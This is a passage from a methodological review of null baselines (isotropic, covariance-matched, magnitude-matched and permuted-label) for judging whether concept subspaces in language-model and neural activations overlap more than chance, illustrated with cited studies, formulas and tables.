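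| Riemenschneider and Frank | 128 | 8 | 2,000 pairs | Mean cosine | 0.211 | 0.944 within a model, 0.216 between models |
| Sharma and colleagues | 3,584 and 4,096 | 2 | 15 subspaces per layer | Mean squared cosine | 0.0005–0.0006 | 0.27–0.67 |

### Low compared with what?

An overlap that is low compared with that of identical subspaces can still be much higher than the overlap between random ones. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the top ten directions of activations for three concepts. The mean squared cosine was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 for political leaning and depression, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. They describe all three overlaps as low.

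The models are Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with 2,304, 3,584 and 2,048 dimensions. At rank 10, k/d is therefore 0.0043, 0.0028 and 0.0049. The measured overlaps are roughly 40 to 120 times these values, so the subspaces for the three concepts overlap far more than expected under the isotropic null.

The right comparison depends on the question. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues want to remove one concept without damaging another, so the relevant comparison is with identity. Removing ten sentiment directions leaves, on average, 81% of the squared length of the political directions (overlap 0.19) and 66% for the depression directions (overlap 0.34). These percentages do not depend on the chance level. Comparison with chance is the right way to test whether the model represents sentiment and politics independently, and it shows that the model does not.

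Part of the excess may come from the average activation rather than from the concepts. The calculation, as the paper defines it, does not subtract this average, so the leading direction for every concept probably lies close to it. One fully shared direction out of ten adds 0.1 to the score, which is about half of the overlap between sentiment and political leaning.

The top ten directions are also only a small part of what the method removes. Its soft projector shrinks some directions more than others and, at one common setting in Gemma-2-2B, has an effective rank of about 196. Two random subspaces of that rank would have an overlap of 0.085. The top-ten scores do not measure how much the full projectors overlap.

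The same ambiguity affects angles. Park and colleagues compared their prediction subspace with the directions that directly set the scores of the answer symbols, such as A or B. They found angles of 65° to 70° and called the two subspaces "clearly separated". These angles are too wide for the subspaces to be the same, which is the hypothesis they were testing. But the angles are also about 20° below chance, so the two subspaces have much in common.

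### A ceiling from resampling

Researchers estimate subspaces from a limited number of prompts, so even two estimates of the same concept rarely have an overlap of 1. The realistic maximum is the overlap between repeated estimates of one concept. Without this maximum for comparison, an overlap of 0.3 could mean that two concepts are mostly different, or that they are identical and the estimates are noisy.

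Sampling noise lowers the measured overlap. In a simple model, noise affects every direction equally, so an estimate of A keeps on average a fraction a of the squared length of each true direction, and an estimate of B keeps a fraction b. If we ignore chance overlap, two independent estimates of A have an expected overlap of a², two estimates of B have b², and an estimate of A and an estimate of B have the true overlap multiplied by ab. The ceiling for comparing A with B is therefore ab, the geometric mean of the two self-overlaps, and dividing the measured overlap by ab estimates the true overlap. Statisticians correct correlations for measurement error in the same way.

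Sharma and colleagues provide the numbers for such a comparison. Their resampling of the prompts was a bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size with replacement, and it gives the self-overlap of each refusal category, such as copyright or deception. We can set it beside the average overlap between different categories:

| Model | Chance | Different categories | Same category, resampled | Ratio of the last two |
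|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0005 | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0006 | 0.266 | 0.402 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0005 | 0.332 | 0.331 | 1.00 |

Llama-3-8B has twice as much overlap between categories as Mistral-7B when compared with chance, but the two models are almost the same when compared with the ceiling. In both, two different categories look as similar as two estimates of one category. The categories may share a subspace, or the estimates may be too noisy to tell them apart. Noise is a bigger worry in Mistral-7B, where the ceiling is only 0.33. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest overlap between categories and the clearest evidence that its categories differ.

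These ratios are rough because Sharma and colleagues averaged the overlap between categories over the last 12 layers but measured the resampled overlap at only one of them. A self-overlap of 0.33 is a weak basis for comparing one category with another, although they conclude from their bootstrap that the subspaces are stable.

Any two bootstrap samples also share many prompts, since a given prompt has about a 40% chance of appearing in both, and this makes their estimates agree more than estimates from fresh data would. A stricter method splits the prompts into two separate halves and estimates each concept once from each half. Comparing A from the first half with B from the second gives the measured overlap, and comparing each concept's two estimates with each other gives the ceiling. All the estimates use the same amount of data, and the two estimates in each comparison share no prompts.

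### How easily real subspaces exceed this baseline

The main objection to the isotropic null is that almost any two subspaces estimated from the same network's activations will overlap more than it predicts, whatever the concepts, because they tend to align with the same high-variance directions. Rejecting the null may therefore be evidence only about the activations in general, not about the two concepts.

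The pass rates reported by Kumar and colleagues support this objection, because a test that 78% to 91% of pairs pass can't identify which concepts have a special relationship. Some of the overlap comes from the arithmetic, since many of the concepts depend on the same digits. To find out which geometric patterns belonged to a concept, the researchers had to remove the directions of related concepts and fit the patterns again. When they did, they found that 81% of the patterns were inherited from related concepts.

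Sharma and colleagues used real jailbreak prompts to measure the overlap between each pair of eight categories of harmful request in three models, for a total of 84 comparisons. In 79 of these, the overlap was at least 0.01 after rounding, or about nine times the chance level or more. Some real overlap is likely because all the categories are kinds of harmful request, so the differences between pairs are more informative than the comparison with chance. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the overlap between "illegal goods and services" and "illegal" was 0.68, while the overlap between disinformation and hate speech rounded to zero.

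Random subspaces are also a weak control for interventions, at least in large activation spaces. When Sharma and colleagues removed a category's subspace from the activations, the model's preference for refusing that category shifted 147 to 319 times as much as when they removed a random rank-2 subspace. A random rank-2 subspace in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 0.05% of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. A stronger control would remove an unrelated subspace that contains as much of the activation's squared length as the category's subspace does.

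The objection does not apply when the subspaces come from separate networks. Riemenschneider and Frank found that subspaces from independently trained models overlapped no more than random ones, presumably because each network develops its own high-variance directions during training.

The isotropic null is also more informative when a score does not exceed it. In the later layers that Park and colleagues studied, the angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces is close to the random value, even though both probes use the same activations. Shared high-variance directions would normally make two such subspaces more aligned, so an angle near chance is stronger evidence of separation than it would be in an isotropic space.

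## Random subspaces drawn from the activation covariance

Most concept subspaces overlap more than the isotropic null predicts, largely because they share high-variance directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, topic subspaces overlap less than those for persona or writing style, but their overlap score of 0.455 is still more than 580 times the chance level.

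A covariance-matched null is a stricter test of whether subspaces overlap more than expected by chance. Its random subspaces are spanned by vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, so they tend to align with the same high-variance directions.

### Why the k1·k2/d rule fails

Anisotropy is the concentration of activation variance in a few directions. The covariance matrix S describes it completely, because the variance of the activations along any unit vector u is uᵀSu. The eigenvectors of S are the principal directions, the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along them, and trace S is the total variance.

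You can draw a covariance-matched subspace of rank k by filling a d × k matrix with independent standard normal numbers, multiplying it by the square root of the activation covariance S, and orthonormalizing the columns. The multiplication stretches each column along the high-variance directions.

The proof of the k1·k2/d rule relied on symmetry under sign flips and swaps of coordinates. If we use the principal directions as coordinates, sign flips still leave the distribution unchanged, so the average projector is still diagonal. But swapping a high-variance direction with a low-variance one changes the distribution, so the diagonal entries are no longer all equal. They still add up to k, but are larger for high-variance directions.

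The expected total overlap of two independent subspaces is the sum, over all principal directions, of the product of the corresponding diagonal entries of their expected projection matrices. In both matrices, these entries are larger for directions with higher variance, so the sum exceeds k1·k2/d unless all the variances are equal.

### Effective dimension

A simple approximation comes from two independent random vectors x and y with mean zero and covariance S. For a fixed y, the average of (x·y)² is yᵀSy. Averaging over y as well gives trace(S²). The average squared length of each vector is trace S. Dividing the average of (x·y)² by the product of the average squared lengths gives

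expected squared cosine ≈ trace(S²) / (trace S)².

The reciprocal of the right-hand side is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio:

D = (trace S)² / trace(S²).

If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D equals n. If all d directions have equal variance, D equals d and the approximation reduces to the isotropic value, 1/d.

For subspaces whose ranks are well below D, the random vectors that span each one are nearly perpendicular, so orthonormalizing them changes little. Each of the k1·k2 pairs of vectors then contributes about 1/D, and

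chance total overlap ≈ k1·k2 / D.

The approximation can be wrong because a ratio of averages can differ from the average of the ratios. The quantity trace(S²)/(trace S)² is exactly the average squared cosine when each pair of vectors is weighted by the product of their squared lengths. This gives more weight to long vectors, which usually lean towards a high-variance direction. For normally distributed vectors, the approximation is therefore never too low for two lines, and it is accurate when all the vectors have nearly the same length. The relative variance of their squared length is 2/D, so the squared length typically varies by about 14% when D = 100 and about 71% when D = 4.

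### When half the variance lies in one direction

Suppose an activation space has 4,096 dimensions, with half the variance in one direction and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 4,095. If the activations are scaled so that each half equals 1, then trace S = 2, trace(S²) is just over 1, and D is almost exactly 4. The approximation gives an expected squared cosine of 0.25 for two random lines, about a thousand times the isotropic value of 0.00024.

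The exact expectation is about half of that. Let g be a standard normal number, the component of a random vector along the dominant direction. The other 4,095 components have a combined squared length very close to 1, because it is a sum of thousands of small independent terms. The fraction of squared length along the dominant direction is therefore g²/(1 + g²), which averages 0.344. The remaining 0.656 is spread evenly over the other directions, so

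expected squared cosine ≈ 0.344² + 0.656²/4,095 ≈ 0.12.

The dominant direction accounts for half the variance but only about a third of a typical vector's squared length, because a few very long vectors contribute much of the variance.

The approximation gets worse as the rank rises. For two rank-10 subspaces it gives a total overlap of 100/4 = 25, which is impossible, since the maximum is 10. Ten random vectors together almost always capture most of the dominant direction, so further vectors can add little overlap along it. The average share of the dominant direction inside a random rank-10 subspace is 0.89, so the expected total overlap is 0.89² plus a small contribution from the other directions, which comes to 0.82.

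A less extreme case behaves much better. If 100 directions share 90% of the variance evenly and the other 3,996 share the rest, D is 123:

| Variance profile | Rank of both subspaces | k²/d | k²/D | Expected total overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in one direction (D = 4) | 1 | 0.00024 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| | 10 | 0.024 | 25 | 0.82 |
| | 50 | 0.61 | 625 | 1.5 |
| 90% in 100 directions (D = 123) | 1 | 0.00024 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
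| | 10 | 0.024 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| | 50 | 0.61 | 20 | 18 |

With D = 123, the approximation is about 2% too high at rank 10 and about 15% at rank 50. With D = 4, it is unusable at any rank. Simulation is therefore the better choice whenever D is small or either rank exceeds about a tenth of D.

Simulation is also the practical way to get the spread of the squared cosine, which is very wide when one direction dominates the variance. For two random lines, when one direction holds half the variance, the mean squared cosine is 0.12 but the 95th percentile is about 0.44.

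Many language models are more extreme than this. If one direction carries a share w of the variance, the effective dimension D is at most 1/w². In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, that share is 70% to 99.9%, so D is between 1 and about 2. They trace the dominant direction to massive activations, unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of these occur at the first token. Excluding that token cuts the leading direction's share from 97% to 3%, which puts D between 33 and about 1,100. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same step leaves the share at 99.7%.

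### Matching the null to the measurement

The covariance S should come from the same kind of tokens as the concept subspaces. If a researcher estimates concepts from the last token of each prompt but computes S over all tokens, the null may have a dominant direction that is barely present in the concept vectors, which would make the chance level much too high.

If the analysis doesn't subtract the mean activation, every estimated subspace is likely to include it. The null should then use the average of xxᵀ in place of S, because that average also includes the mean.

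The right covariance also depends on how the researcher obtained the subspaces. The difference between two independent activations has covariance 2S, and the average of n of them has covariance S/n. These differ from S only in scale, which doesn't affect directions, so draws from S are a reasonable model for class means and their differences when the classes are unrelated. They are a poor model for some probes. A least-squares probe without regularisation multiplies by the inverse of S. When its labels are random, its weight vectors have a covariance proportional to S⁻¹, so they have small components in high-variance directions. In the half-variance case, two such probes would have a chance squared cosine of about 0.00024, the isotropic value, on the same activations that give 0.12 for raw draws. Regularisation moves the weights back towards the high-variance directions, so many real probes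 fall between these two values. Researchers can shuffle the labels and retrain the probe instead of working out the right covariance.

Researchers also have to choose whether to randomise one subspace or both. Under the isotropic null the choice makes no difference, but here it can make a large one. In the half-variance case, a fixed line along the dominant direction has an expected squared cosine of 0.34 with a random draw, compared with 0.00016 for a fixed line perpendicular to it. Randomising both subspaces gives a baseline for typical pairs from this network, while keeping the measured subspace A fixed gives a baseline specific to A, which is stricter if A lies along the dominant direction.

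Effective dimension alone cannot settle these questions, because it depends only on the eigenvalues. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point about IsoScore\*, another one-number measure of anisotropy: two covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues get the same score even if their variance lies in completely different subspaces. This matters when the two concept subspaces come from activations with different covariances, S₁ and S₂. The approximate squared cosine is then

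trace(S₁S₂) / (trace S₁ · trace S₂).

Two networks could each have D = 4 and still have a chance squared cosine of about 0.0002 if their dominant directions are perpendicular. This fits Riemenschneider and Frank's finding that subspaces from independently trained models overlap no more than uniformly random ones do.

### More orthogonal than chance in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists were using covariance-matched nulls before they became a concern for language models. Their activation space has one dimension per recorded neuron, and they often ask whether two subspaces overlap less than expected by chance. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another as the animals prepared and then made reaching movements. Most of the neurons were active in both phases,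 and the researchers wanted to know whether the population still used different directions for each.

They computed the top ten principal components of the activity in each phase and used an alignment index to compare the subspaces these components span. The index is the variance of the preparatory activity inside the movement subspace, divided by the most variance of that activity that any ten-dimensional subspace could capture. Unlike the normalised overlap, it gives more weight to directions in which the preparatory activity varies more.

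The index was close to zero in both monkeys. To test whether chance could explain this, Elsayed and colleagues estimated the covariance from all times in the task and drew 10,000 random subspaces from it. The random subspaces had a higher index than the real ones (p < 0.001). The researchers had reason to expect the real subspaces to have the higher index, since preparing a reach and making it are related. Simulated data from four existing models of the motor cortex also had significantly higher indices than the real data.

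Random subspaces drawn from the activation covariance overlap more by chance than uniformly drawn ones, so using them as the null makes it easier to claim that two observed subspaces are separate. The argument for this higher baseline is that uniform draws include many directions in which the neurons hardly vary. In a space of 127 neurons, a uniformly random ten-dimensional subspace captures only about 8% of the variance on average. Low overlap that comes from including unused directions tells us little about how the brain organises its activity.

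### Two nulls with opposite verdicts

In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to people. They recorded 726 neurons from 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase prey around a screen. They mapped how each neuron's firing depended on the player's position, the prey's position and, in some patients, a predator's position or the direction of gaze. They then computed the alignment index between the top ten directions for different maps.

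The indices ranged from 0.12 to 0.24. As a baseline, the researchers drew 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces for each pair of maps from the covariance of the two maps combined. The index between self and chosen prey was 0.15, significantly below this baseline (p < 0.001). The researchers describe the maps' subspaces as semi-orthogonal.

The isotropic null leads to the opposite conclusion on the same data. The top ten directions for the player's own position captured 12.4% of the variance in the maps for the chosen prey, about nine times the 1.4% that a uniform random ten-dimensional subspace of a 726-dimensional space would capture on average. The same overlap is below the chance level based on the activation covariance, so "more orthogonal than chance" means little unless a study specifies which null it used.

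Pure noise can also pass a test for separation that uses this null. Each set of maps divides the screen into 36 squares, so it spans at most 36 directions in the 726-dimensional space. Two sets of independent noise would span nearly perpendicular subspaces, but random draws from their combined covariance would mix directions from both sets and overlap with each. The real index would therefore fall below the baseline even though neither set of maps contained any information.

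The study's own checks suggest that noise is a serious concern. Chericoni and colleagues split the trials in half at random 500 times and compared covariance matrices. The similarity between self and chosen prey was at least as high as the similarity between two halves of the self data in about half of the splits (52%). If two estimates of the same map are no more similar than estimates of different maps, a low index between different maps is weak evidence that the brain separates them. A classifier trained to tell left from right using the player's position was 73% accurate on the chosen prey's position, so the maps do contain real information, but this result is evidence of shared structure rather than separation.

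### A magnitude-matched null for language models

A null can preserve features of the data other than the covariance. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared models from different families through their outputs, because their activation spaces have no common coordinates. For each model, he found the directions in which a small change to the final activation most alters the next-word probabilities. He then described each direction by how much it raises or lowers the probability of every word in a shared vocabulary. The top six directions of each model span a subspace that can be compared across models.

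The average overlap between models from different families was 0.698. Picozzi compared it with two nulls:

| Null | What it preserves | What it randomises | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | The collection of probability changes | Which word each change belongs to | 0.025 |
| Magnitude-matched | How much each word's probability moves | The direction of each word's movement | 0.636 |

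The models seem to share almost everything when their overlap is compared with the shuffled null. Their overlap exceeds the magnitude-matched null by only 0.063 (95% interval 0.056 to 0.070), which is about 9% of the raw overlap.

The second baseline is so high because, when a model is nearly certain that the next word is one of three or four candidates, almost any change to its activation shifts probability among those candidates and has little effect on the rest of the vocabulary. Two models that predict the same candidates will have overlapping subspaces for this reason alone. If the overlap is a mean squared cosine, 0.636 is the chance level for uniform random rank-6 subspaces in a space of only nine or ten dimensions.

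The corrected score falls from 0.69 with the shuffled null to 0.17 with the magnitude-matched null. The remaining excess is small but does not look like an artefact, because it is larger between models of the same family (0.088) than between models of different families (0.064). Sharing a tokenizer makes no difference by itself (0.061).

### When an overlap near 1 is unsurprising

Jha and colleagues' result is a good test of how much the choice of null matters. Their overlap score for correct and incorrect answers was about 1 in the small group of high-activation coordinates. In their appendix, they derive the isotropic expectation, note that it is near zero when the dimension is much larger than the ranks, and conclude that the overlap reflects "mathematically profound shared structure".

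In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the group contains only about 70 of the 1,536 coordinates, so the chance level of the square-root score would be well above zero, at about 0.38 for rank 10 and 0.71 for rank 35.

Anisotropy is a bigger problem. The average activation is far from zero in these coordinates, so unless the analysis subtracts it, it will probably be the leading direction of both the correct-answer and incorrect-answer subspaces. The two subspaces are also not independent, because the answers come from the same model responding to the same prompts.

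If correctness had no effect on the activations, correct and incorrect answers would have the same covariance. With enough data, their top principal components would normally converge on the same subspace, and the overlap would approach 1. The observed value is therefore what we should expect if the only shared structure is that both sets of activations come from the same network. It rules out independent random subspaces, but there was no reason to expect those.

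Random draws from S would also be too low a baseline here. In the half-variance case, two random draws have an average squared cosine of 0.12, while the top principal components of two large samples both lie almost exactly along the dominant direction, so their squared cosine is near 1. A null for principal components has to repeat the whole estimation by drawing two samples of the right size, running the analysis on each, and comparing the results.

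The overlap is compatible with the paper's broader claim that these coordinates barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it cannot establish that claim, because two sets of points can span the same subspace and still occupy separate regions within it. The paper has stronger evidence that the model depends on these coordinates in general. Removing them from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 10 to 2.4 million, while removing the same number of other coordinates raised it only to about 38.

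### Can the null absorb real shared structure?

The main objection to a covariance-matched null is that it may treat part of the relationship a researcher is looking for as background. Suppose a model uses one direction for both politeness and positive sentiment, this direction carries half the variance, and the estimated directions for the two concepts have a squared cosine of 0.40. This is more than 1,600 times the isotropic chance level, but it is below the 95th percentile of the covariance-matched null, 0.44. A researcher who relied on that null would report no significant overlap and miss the shared direction.

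The problem is worst when the covariance comes from the concept prompts themselves, because any direction the concepts share then raises the baseline it is compared against. Picozzi's magnitude-matched null has a similar weakness. Two models that assign high probability to the same words have learned something in common, and his null removes most of that similarity before measuring what is left.

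A covariance-matched null tests only whether two subspaces overlap more than random subspaces with the same variance profile would. If the observed overlap falls within the null distribution, high-variance directions are enough to explain it, without any special link between the pair. The concepts that the subspaces represent could still be related.

Researchers can reduce the absorption by estimating S from general text that involves neither concept. They can also remove the dominant direction from the activations and repeat the comparison. In the half-variance case, removing it raises the effective dimension from 4 to 4,095 and lowers the chance squared cosine from 0.12 to 0.00024, so even a slight remaining alignment between politeness and sentiment would be noticeable.

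## Subspaces estimated from permuted labels

A permuted-label null shows how much two concept subspaces would overlap if the concept labels had no link to the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels among the prompts, estimates the subspaces again by the same method and measures their overlap. Because shuffling leaves the activations unchanged, the null reflects their covariance, the number of prompts and the quirks of the method, and the researcher doesn't have to model any of these.

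### The procedure

1. Shuffle the labels.
2. Repeat every step of the estimation that used them, including any choice of rank, regularisation strength or layer.
3. Compute the overlap with the same formula as for the real labels.
4. Repeat these steps B times and calculate

p = (1 + number of permuted scores at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

If there are few possible labellings, a researcher can try all of them. The count then already includes the real labelling, so the researcher does not need to add one to it.

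Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) did this for a probe in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*. They labeled eight exam subjects as knowledge (such as anatomy) and eight as reasoning (such as formal logic), then trained probes to tell the two groups apart from a model's activations. There are 12,870 ways to assign the labels with eight subjects in each group. For each assignment, they chose the best layer and component of the network again and refitted the probe, because keeping the layer that worked best for the real labels would have given the real score an unfair advantage.

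Choosing the rank again for each permutation keeps the test valid but can make it less likely to detect a real relationship. Suppose a researcher keeps enough directions to capture 80% of the variation among the seven weekday means. With the real labels, two directions might be enough, because most of the weekday structure lies in a plane. Shuffled labels spread the variation over all six available dimensions, so the same rule may keep about five directions, and subspaces of higher rank overlap more by chance. Fixing the rank in advance avoids this problem.

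### Which labels can be shuffled

A permutation test is valid if every allowed shuffle would be as likely as the real labelling when no relationship exists. This condition, called exchangeability, often fails when prompts come in groups, and the remedy depends on whether the label varies within a group.

In Gupta and colleagues' weekday prompts, each of the 20 sentence templates appears once with each day, so differences between templates cancel out when they average the activations for a day. Shuffling the day labels freely could give one "day" three prompts from the same template and none from another. The shuffled means would then also reflect template differences, and the null subspaces would lean towards directions that the real ones could not pick up. Shuffling the days separately within each template keeps the design balanced.

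*ParaGeo* (2026) uses this kind of block shuffling to study paralinguistic variation, meaning differences in how people say a sentence rather than in its words. It shuffles 80 class labels independently within each sentence, because using the same shuffle for all sentences would only rename the classes and leave the structure intact. The real labels gave a mean cosine of 0.285, while 1,000 shuffles averaged 0.017, with a 95th percentile of 0.031.

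If every prompt in a group has the same label, the permutation has to relabel the whole group together. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad used 100 questions from each subject, so their 1,600 questions provide only 16 independent labels. A probe can recognise anatomy questions by their vocabulary, and shuffling the labels of individual questions would remove this advantage from the null but not from the real data. When they split the subjects arbitrarily, a probe trained and tested on the same subjects gave a significant result, but a probe tested on new subjects did not.

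Even a valid test may detect something other than the concept. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad tested probes in five models, using the real split and whole subjects as the unit, and found them significant in all five (p between 0.0016 and 0.0042). But a classifier that used only the text of the questions did nearly as well as the probes, and the difference was not significant in any model.

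*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports a similar result. To test whether different encoders arrange words in similar ways, it shuffles word labels only among words of equal length, so that length alone cannot produce a match. Every real score, including those for an untrained network, exceeded all 1,000 shuffled scores. An untrained network can respond similarly to inputs that look similar, so a low p-value does not show that training created the structure.

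### What three estimators produce from shuffled labels

The permuted-label null depends heavily on how the researcher estimates the subspace. For difference-of-means directions, its covariance has an exact formula. Suppose there are n prompts, half with label sᵢ = +1 and half with sᵢ = −1, and subtract the overall mean so that the activations xᵢ add up to zero. The difference of class means is

w = (2/n)·Σ sᵢxᵢ.

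Over all shuffles, w averages zero. The labels of two different prompts have an average product of −1/(n−1), because the labels add up to zero. The activations also add up to zero, so the sum of xᵢxⱼᵀ over all pairs of different prompts is −Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Therefore

Cov(w) = (4/n²)·[1 + 1/(n−1)]·Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ = (4/n)·S,

where S is the sample covariance of the activations. With many prompts, w is also approximately normal, so shuffled class means reproduce the covariance-matched null. In the example where one direction holds half the variance, two independent shuffles give an average squared cosine of about 0.12.

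The factor 4/n affects only the length of w, so collecting more prompts makes the estimate from the real labels more accurate without lowering this null. S also includes the variance between the real classes, so real shared structure can raise this null, as it can the covariance-matched null.

A linear discriminant multiplies the difference of means by S⁻¹. Shuffling the labels does not change S, so

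Cov(w) = S⁻¹·(4/n)S·S⁻¹ = (4/n)·S⁻¹.

This is the case of an unregularised probe with random labels, so the chance squared cosine in the half-variance example is again 0.00024.

Most probes add a penalty η on large weights, which replaces S⁻¹ with (S + ηI)⁻¹. Along a principal direction with variance v, the variance of the shuffled weights is then proportional to

v / (v + η)²,

which is largest for directions whose variance equals the penalty. In the half-variance example, a penalty equal to the variance of the dominant direction gives a chance squared cosine of about 0.025, and a very large penalty brings it back to 0.12. Two researchers can therefore face chance levels that differ by a factor of 500 on the same activations, just because they regularise their probes differently.

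When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, S has no inverse, and all the estimated directions lie in the span of the centred activations, which has at most n − 1 dimensions. With 500 prompts, two independently shuffled directions therefore have an average squared cosine of at least 1/499, about eight times the value for isotropic directions in 4,096 dimensions. A chance level computed from shuffled labels already includes this increase.

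Comparing the top principal components of each class gives very different results, because shuffling turns the classes into random halves of the same data, and both sets of components converge on those of the whole dataset. In the half-variance example with 250 prompts per class, the leading components of the two halves have an average squared cosine of about 0.99.

The null overlap approaches 1 only if the variance drops clearly after the last component kept. If ten components are kept in the same example, the subspaces share the dominant direction, but the other nine directions are almost arbitrary because all the remaining directions have equal variance. The normalised overlap is then only about 0.10.

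| Estimator | Where shuffled estimates point | Chance squared cosine, one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | Towards high-variance directions | 0.12 |
| Linear discriminant, no penalty | Away from high-variance directions | 0.00024 |
| Leading component of each class, 250 prompts each | Almost the same direction | 0.99 |

When the overlaps from shuffled labels are close to 1, a high real overlap is uninformative, and the useful test is whether the real overlap is below nearly all the shuffled ones. If it is, the two classes occupy different subspaces.

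### Shuffling two sets of labels

Comparing two concepts involves two sets of labels, and what a researcher shuffles determines which hypothesis the test addresses. In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) estimated directions for valence and arousal in English, Polish and French word embeddings (vectors that represent word meanings), and for dominance (a feeling of control) in English and Polish only. They then measured the cosine between each property's directions in two languages.

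To test whether the directions are related, they shuffled the ratings among the words of each language, giving a null centred on 0. To test whether the directions differ, they pooled the words of both languages and shuffled which language each word belonged to. This gives two random samples from the same pool, so the null is close to 1. The cosine for English and Polish valence was between 0.87 and 0.89 (95% interval), which is far above the null for unrelated directions but could still be significantly below the null for identical ones.

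When both concepts are labelled on the same prompts, the two sets of labels can be shuffled independently or jointly. Joint shuffling keeps each prompt's pair of labels together, which preserves any correlation between the concepts. Politeness and positive sentiment, for example, often occur together, and independent shuffling would remove that correlation.

Let r be the correlation between the two sets of labels, and let wₐ and w_b be the estimated directions, scaled to have the same covariance. Each can be a difference of class means, or the covariance between the activations and a numerical label. Under joint shuffling,

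w_b = r·wₐ + √(1 − r²)·w′,

where w′ is approximately independent of wₐ and has the same covariance. If the effective dimension is high, wₐ and w′ are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, so the cosine between wₐ and w_b is close to r. Two balanced yes/no labels that agree on 80% of prompts have a correlation of 0.6. Their directions would typically be about 53° apart even if the network represented neither concept.

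Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, used joint shuffling on four models that played 144 two-player games. In each layer, they estimated one direction for how strongly the payoffs favour an action and another for the model's choice. The two labels are correlated because the models tend to follow the payoffs. The researchers shuffled both labels together across games, keeping the four versions of each game together. The median angle under this null was near 55°, the angle that a label correlation of about 0.57 would produce.

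In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the two directions were 39° apart in the final layer. This angle was within the permuted range (p = 0.28), although it would look like strong alignment if compared with 90°. In the other three models, the angle fell below that range only in later layers. Ferraz and colleagues could therefore separate alignment in the activations from alignment that merely follows from the models' behaviour.

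### One shuffle for all layers or one for each

When the same concept is compared at two layers, the labels can be shuffled the same way at both or separately at each. Each transformer layer adds an update to a running activation vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. A prompt with an unusual activation at layer 10 therefore tends to be unusual in a similar direction at layer 20. Using the same shuffle at both layers groups the same prompts together, so their unusual activations produce similar directions at both.

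Let S₁ and S₂ be the covariances of the activations at the two layers, and C the matrix of covariances between them. For directions w₁ and w₂ estimated from shuffled class means, the average of (w₁·w₂)² is proportional to

- trace(S₁S₂) with independent shuffles;
- trace(S₁S₂) + (trace C)² + trace(C²) with a shared shuffle, if the directions are approximately normal.

The term (trace C)² is usually by far the largest. Suppose the layers in between add an independent update with the same covariance as the earlier activations, and the effective dimension is 100. Independent shuffles then give a chance squared cosine of about 0.01, and a shared shuffle gives about 0.5. If a real concept had a squared cosine of 0.4 between the layers, that would be 40 times the chance level from independent shuffles, but the concept's direction would still persist less than a typical direction estimated from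 shuffled labels.

Independent label shuffles test whether the two directions are related at all. In a residual stream they almost always are, so a shared shuffle is better for testing claims that a network preserves one concept in particular.

The choice also matters when researchers run the same test at many layers. Ferraz and colleagues drew 200 new shuffles at every layer, which gives a valid p-value for each layer. They took the first of three consecutive layers with p < 0.05 as the point where alignment begins. With 81 layers, about four would fall below 0.05 by chance, and these would tend to be adjacent because neighbouring layers have similar activations. Three in a row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Applying each shuffle to every layer would show how often such runs occur by chance. Ferraz and colleagues call these starting points exploratory.

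### Rebuilding an axis or keeping it fixed

In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a direction for the social scale of a role, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. They had language models answer questions in 75 roles, 15 at each of five levels, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the mean of the top two levels minus the mean of the bottom two. The rank correlation between positions along it and the levels was 0.947 in Qwen3-8B and 0.946 in Llama-3.1-8B.

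The axis also makes an angle of only 14° with the first principal component of the 75 role vectors in Qwen, and 16° in Llama. The study tested these results with four permutation schemes of 20,000 draws each. The p-values below are for Qwen and then Llama:

| Scheme | Alignment with first component | Ordering of roles | Gap between top two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all levels, rebuild the axis | 0.0011, 0.0007 | 0.131, 0.071 | 0.32, 0.32 |
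| Shuffle only the roles used in the axis, rebuild it | 0.0026, 0.0016 | 0.154, 0.090 | 0.31, 0.31 |
| Build an axis from two random groups of 30 roles | 0.0014, 0.0011 | 0.132, 0.072 | 0.32, 0.32 |
| Keep the axis, shuffle the levels | – | 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.42, 0.42 |

With the axis fixed, the ordering had the smallest p-value that 20,000 draws allow. This comparison is unfair because the researchers used the real levels, not the shuffled ones, to build the axis. When they rebuilt the axis in each draw, the ordering was no longer significant.

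A contrast between two random groups is a difference of means, so its covariance is proportional to that of the role vectors. In Qwen, one direction accounts for 53% of the role vectors' variance and nearly coincides with the social-scale axis. Many random contrasts partly align with this direction and therefore also rank the roles by social scale. About one in eight ranks them at least as well as the real axis does.

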